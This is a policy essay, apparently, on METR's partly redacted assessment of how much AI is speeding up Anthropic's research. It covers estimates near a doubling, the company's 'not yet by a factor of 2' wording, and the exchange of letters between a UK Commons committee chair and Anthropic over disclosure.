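| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment of most of the METR team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them |

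The 95 percent interval understates the uncertainty because it covers uncertainty about each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. METR said that most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. It also said that the lower figure of 1.4 may be due to Anthropic's earlier scores being too low, or to its models being less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

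METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October, with other factors playing a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about the cause, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Research overall may speed up less than individual work, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

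Including data on unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one jump with Mythos and then gone back to its old pace, but that the internal models make this argument hard to defend. Mowshowitz also notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Most legislators had little chance of guessing METR's figure if a specialist who follows these companies closely was that far from it.

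### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as the October terms allowed. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This may be the most alarming finding in the assessment, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks behind it, so a sceptic who expects computing power to become the limit soon can't check whether METR considered that properly.

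METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa quotes it. Readers had to trust that judgment as well as METR's honesty because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. The METR team wasn't unanimous about the final estimate. Another expert might read the same evidence and settle on 1.4, and the public would have no way of finding out.

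Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, admitted on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that the details had commercial value and that rivals could use them to speed up their own work.

The number of redactions is a poor measure of how open Anthropic was. The company cut nothing from METR's review of the misalignment chapter, but Jurkovic and colleagues had based that review solely on the internal Risk Report and described it as relatively lightweight. The team that studied acceleration saw training metrics, forecasts for a future model and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was helping, so it had much more confidential information to write about.

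### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and said it thought this was more likely too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

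METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold seems to be at or near a doubling. In its companion review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra read METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy and wrote that the company appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

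The public version could have misled readers about how close Anthropic was to a doubling. It didn't show whether the estimate was 1.3 or 1.97, and it left out that Anthropic might already be past 2. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company put the chance of that at one in three, while a reader who saw only "not yet" would have guessed one in twenty. A legislator could reasonably wait at one in twenty but start preparing a law at one in three.

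Anthropic has a decent defence. The sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, and the company believed the true figure was probably lower. Nor had it hidden the general direction. On the day the news broke, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported the signs of acceleration and the company's growing uncertainty about the risks of autonomous systems. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". About six weeks later, according to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Anyone who read both documents would have placed the speed-up between 1.5 and 2.

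METR's November estimate doesn't show that the sentence was false, because the two figures measure different things. Anthropic was comparing its research with how fast it would go without AI. METR compared the pace of improvement with an earlier period. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then without that extra help Anthropic would be going at 1.2 times its old pace, and

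2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.67.

On these figures, AI's newer contribution multiplies the pace by about 1.67. The true figure for AI would be somewhat higher, because AI was already helping a little in the earlier period. With METR's high figure of 3 instead of 2, the same calculation gives 3 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.14. So METR's evidence is compatible with Anthropic being on either side of the line, as the private report also conceded.

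The public sentence therefore gave Anthropic's best guess accurately but was misleading about how sure the company was. "Probably just under 2, but possibly over" would have been nearly as short, and the extra words seem unlikely to have helped a competitor. Three months later Anthropic let METR publish "around twice", which weakens any argument that rivals would hurry if they heard that its research had doubled in speed.

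The early warning was also more valuable in August than in November. When METR (2026) reviewed the February report, it could draw on months of public use of the model. Nobody outside Anthropic had such evidence about Model 2, which the company was using internally and had no plans to release.

### The letters between Parliament and Anthropic

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of operations in Britain and Ireland. He asked for the complete version of METR's assessment by 4 December or, failing that, an explanation of each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

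In a letter dated 4 December, White (2026) wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called them serious. But White justified all of the redactions on the single ground that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. Anthropic was therefore "not able to provide the Committee with the unredacted report", and it would not supply the missing passages separately either.

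White conceded the main point against the redactions, writing, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. White also pointed out that Amodei had called in September for companies to "pace the frontier", and had just proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement.

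This proposal makes the refusal harder to defend. Legislators can't set a speed limit without deciding how to measure speed, and METR's estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. The part Anthropic removed presumably contains some of the evidence that would help them choose.

Byrne replied the same day and asked again for the unredacted version, this time "on a confidential basis" and by 11 December. Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee". He also complained that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition with their peers ahead of public safety. No reply from Anthropic had appeared by 5 December.

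In the United States, the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees. He would have preferred fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if that was what it took to get any assessment at all. This tradeoff is a serious consideration for Byrne's committee too, because some companies may stop inviting METR in if they learn that doing so leads to demands for everything METR saw.

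### Would a rival gain, and would less detail have been enough?

Anthropic's claim of competitive harm is much more believable here than it would be for a governance questionnaire. METR received measurements of several stages of training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. It also learned how much computing power went to each area. A competitor could use this information to decide where to spend its own money. For some of the evidence Anthropic shared, the table covers the last part of the test for competitive secrets, which is whether a less detailed statement would be enough. Anthropic may not have redacted all of this evidence.

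| Evidence METR received | What a rival might learn | A less detailed statement |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power by area of training | How Anthropic divides its budget | Whether a change in the split could explain the acceleration |
| Training metrics | Which stage of training is improving fastest | Whether they support a speed-up nearer 1.3, 2 or 3 |
| Forecasts for a future model | How strong the next model will be, and perhaps when it will arrive | The forecast itself, after release |
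| Analysis of bottlenecks | Which obstacles to remove first | How likely each broad kind of obstacle is to slow progress |
| Interviews with staff | Techniques that work | Views on the cause of the speed-up, with techniques left out |

METR published some statements of this kind, such as its finding that computing power didn't explain the acceleration. Readers could use these to understand its reasoning, but not to repeat it. It would have helped most if METR could have published the information in the second row, which is how strongly each hidden piece of evidence favoured one estimate over another. Outsiders could then have seen whether its conclusion rested on one measurement or on six that agreed. A rival would have learned very little about how to train a model.

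A summary can't replace the full evidence when experts disagree about what that evidence means. The company should then show the full version to a qualified outsider. Anthropic can fairly say it has done this, because METR read the material and published its opinion. But METR can't write a law or question a minister, and nobody else can check whether its opinion is right.

### Whether the committee could keep a secret

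White's commercial argument is about rivals, and a parliamentary committee isn't one, so the argument applies to the committee only if its copy might leak or its members might decide to publish it. White mentions neither risk in the letter. Byrne doesn't explain how the committee would protect the document.

They have some reason to worry. In 2018 another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed, and published about 250 pages of them. The case shows that a committee may decide that the public interest outweighs a company's wishes, though it doesn't show that MPs break promises of confidentiality, because that committee had never made Facebook one. Committees decide collectively what to publish, so a formal decision by all the members would protect Anthropic better than a letter from the chair.

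Leaks are the other risk. The Commons can punish an MP who leaks a committee's private papers, and in 1999 it suspended Ernie Ross for passing a draft report to the Foreign Secretary. But suspension is a mild penalty given how much a frontier developer's training data and forecasts might be worth to a competitor. Ordinary committees also lack the arrangements of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members handle secret material under the Official Secrets Act.

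The committee could reduce both risks by asking for less. It needs to know whether the removed evidence supports METR's conclusion and whether any of it should change what Parliament does, neither of which requires the training metrics in a form that an engineer could use. One or two technical advisers could read the full assessment at Anthropic's London office, without making copies, and answer those questions for the members in private. If Anthropic refused even that, fear of a leak would no longer convincingly explain the refusal.

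Britain's AI Security Institute could read it instead. It has the technical staff, and White's letter praises the company's work with it. But the institute is part of the government whose AI policy the committee is supposed to examine, and it depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access to the next model. Advisers chosen by the committee would have neither problem, though Anthropic should be able to object to anyone who works for a competitor.
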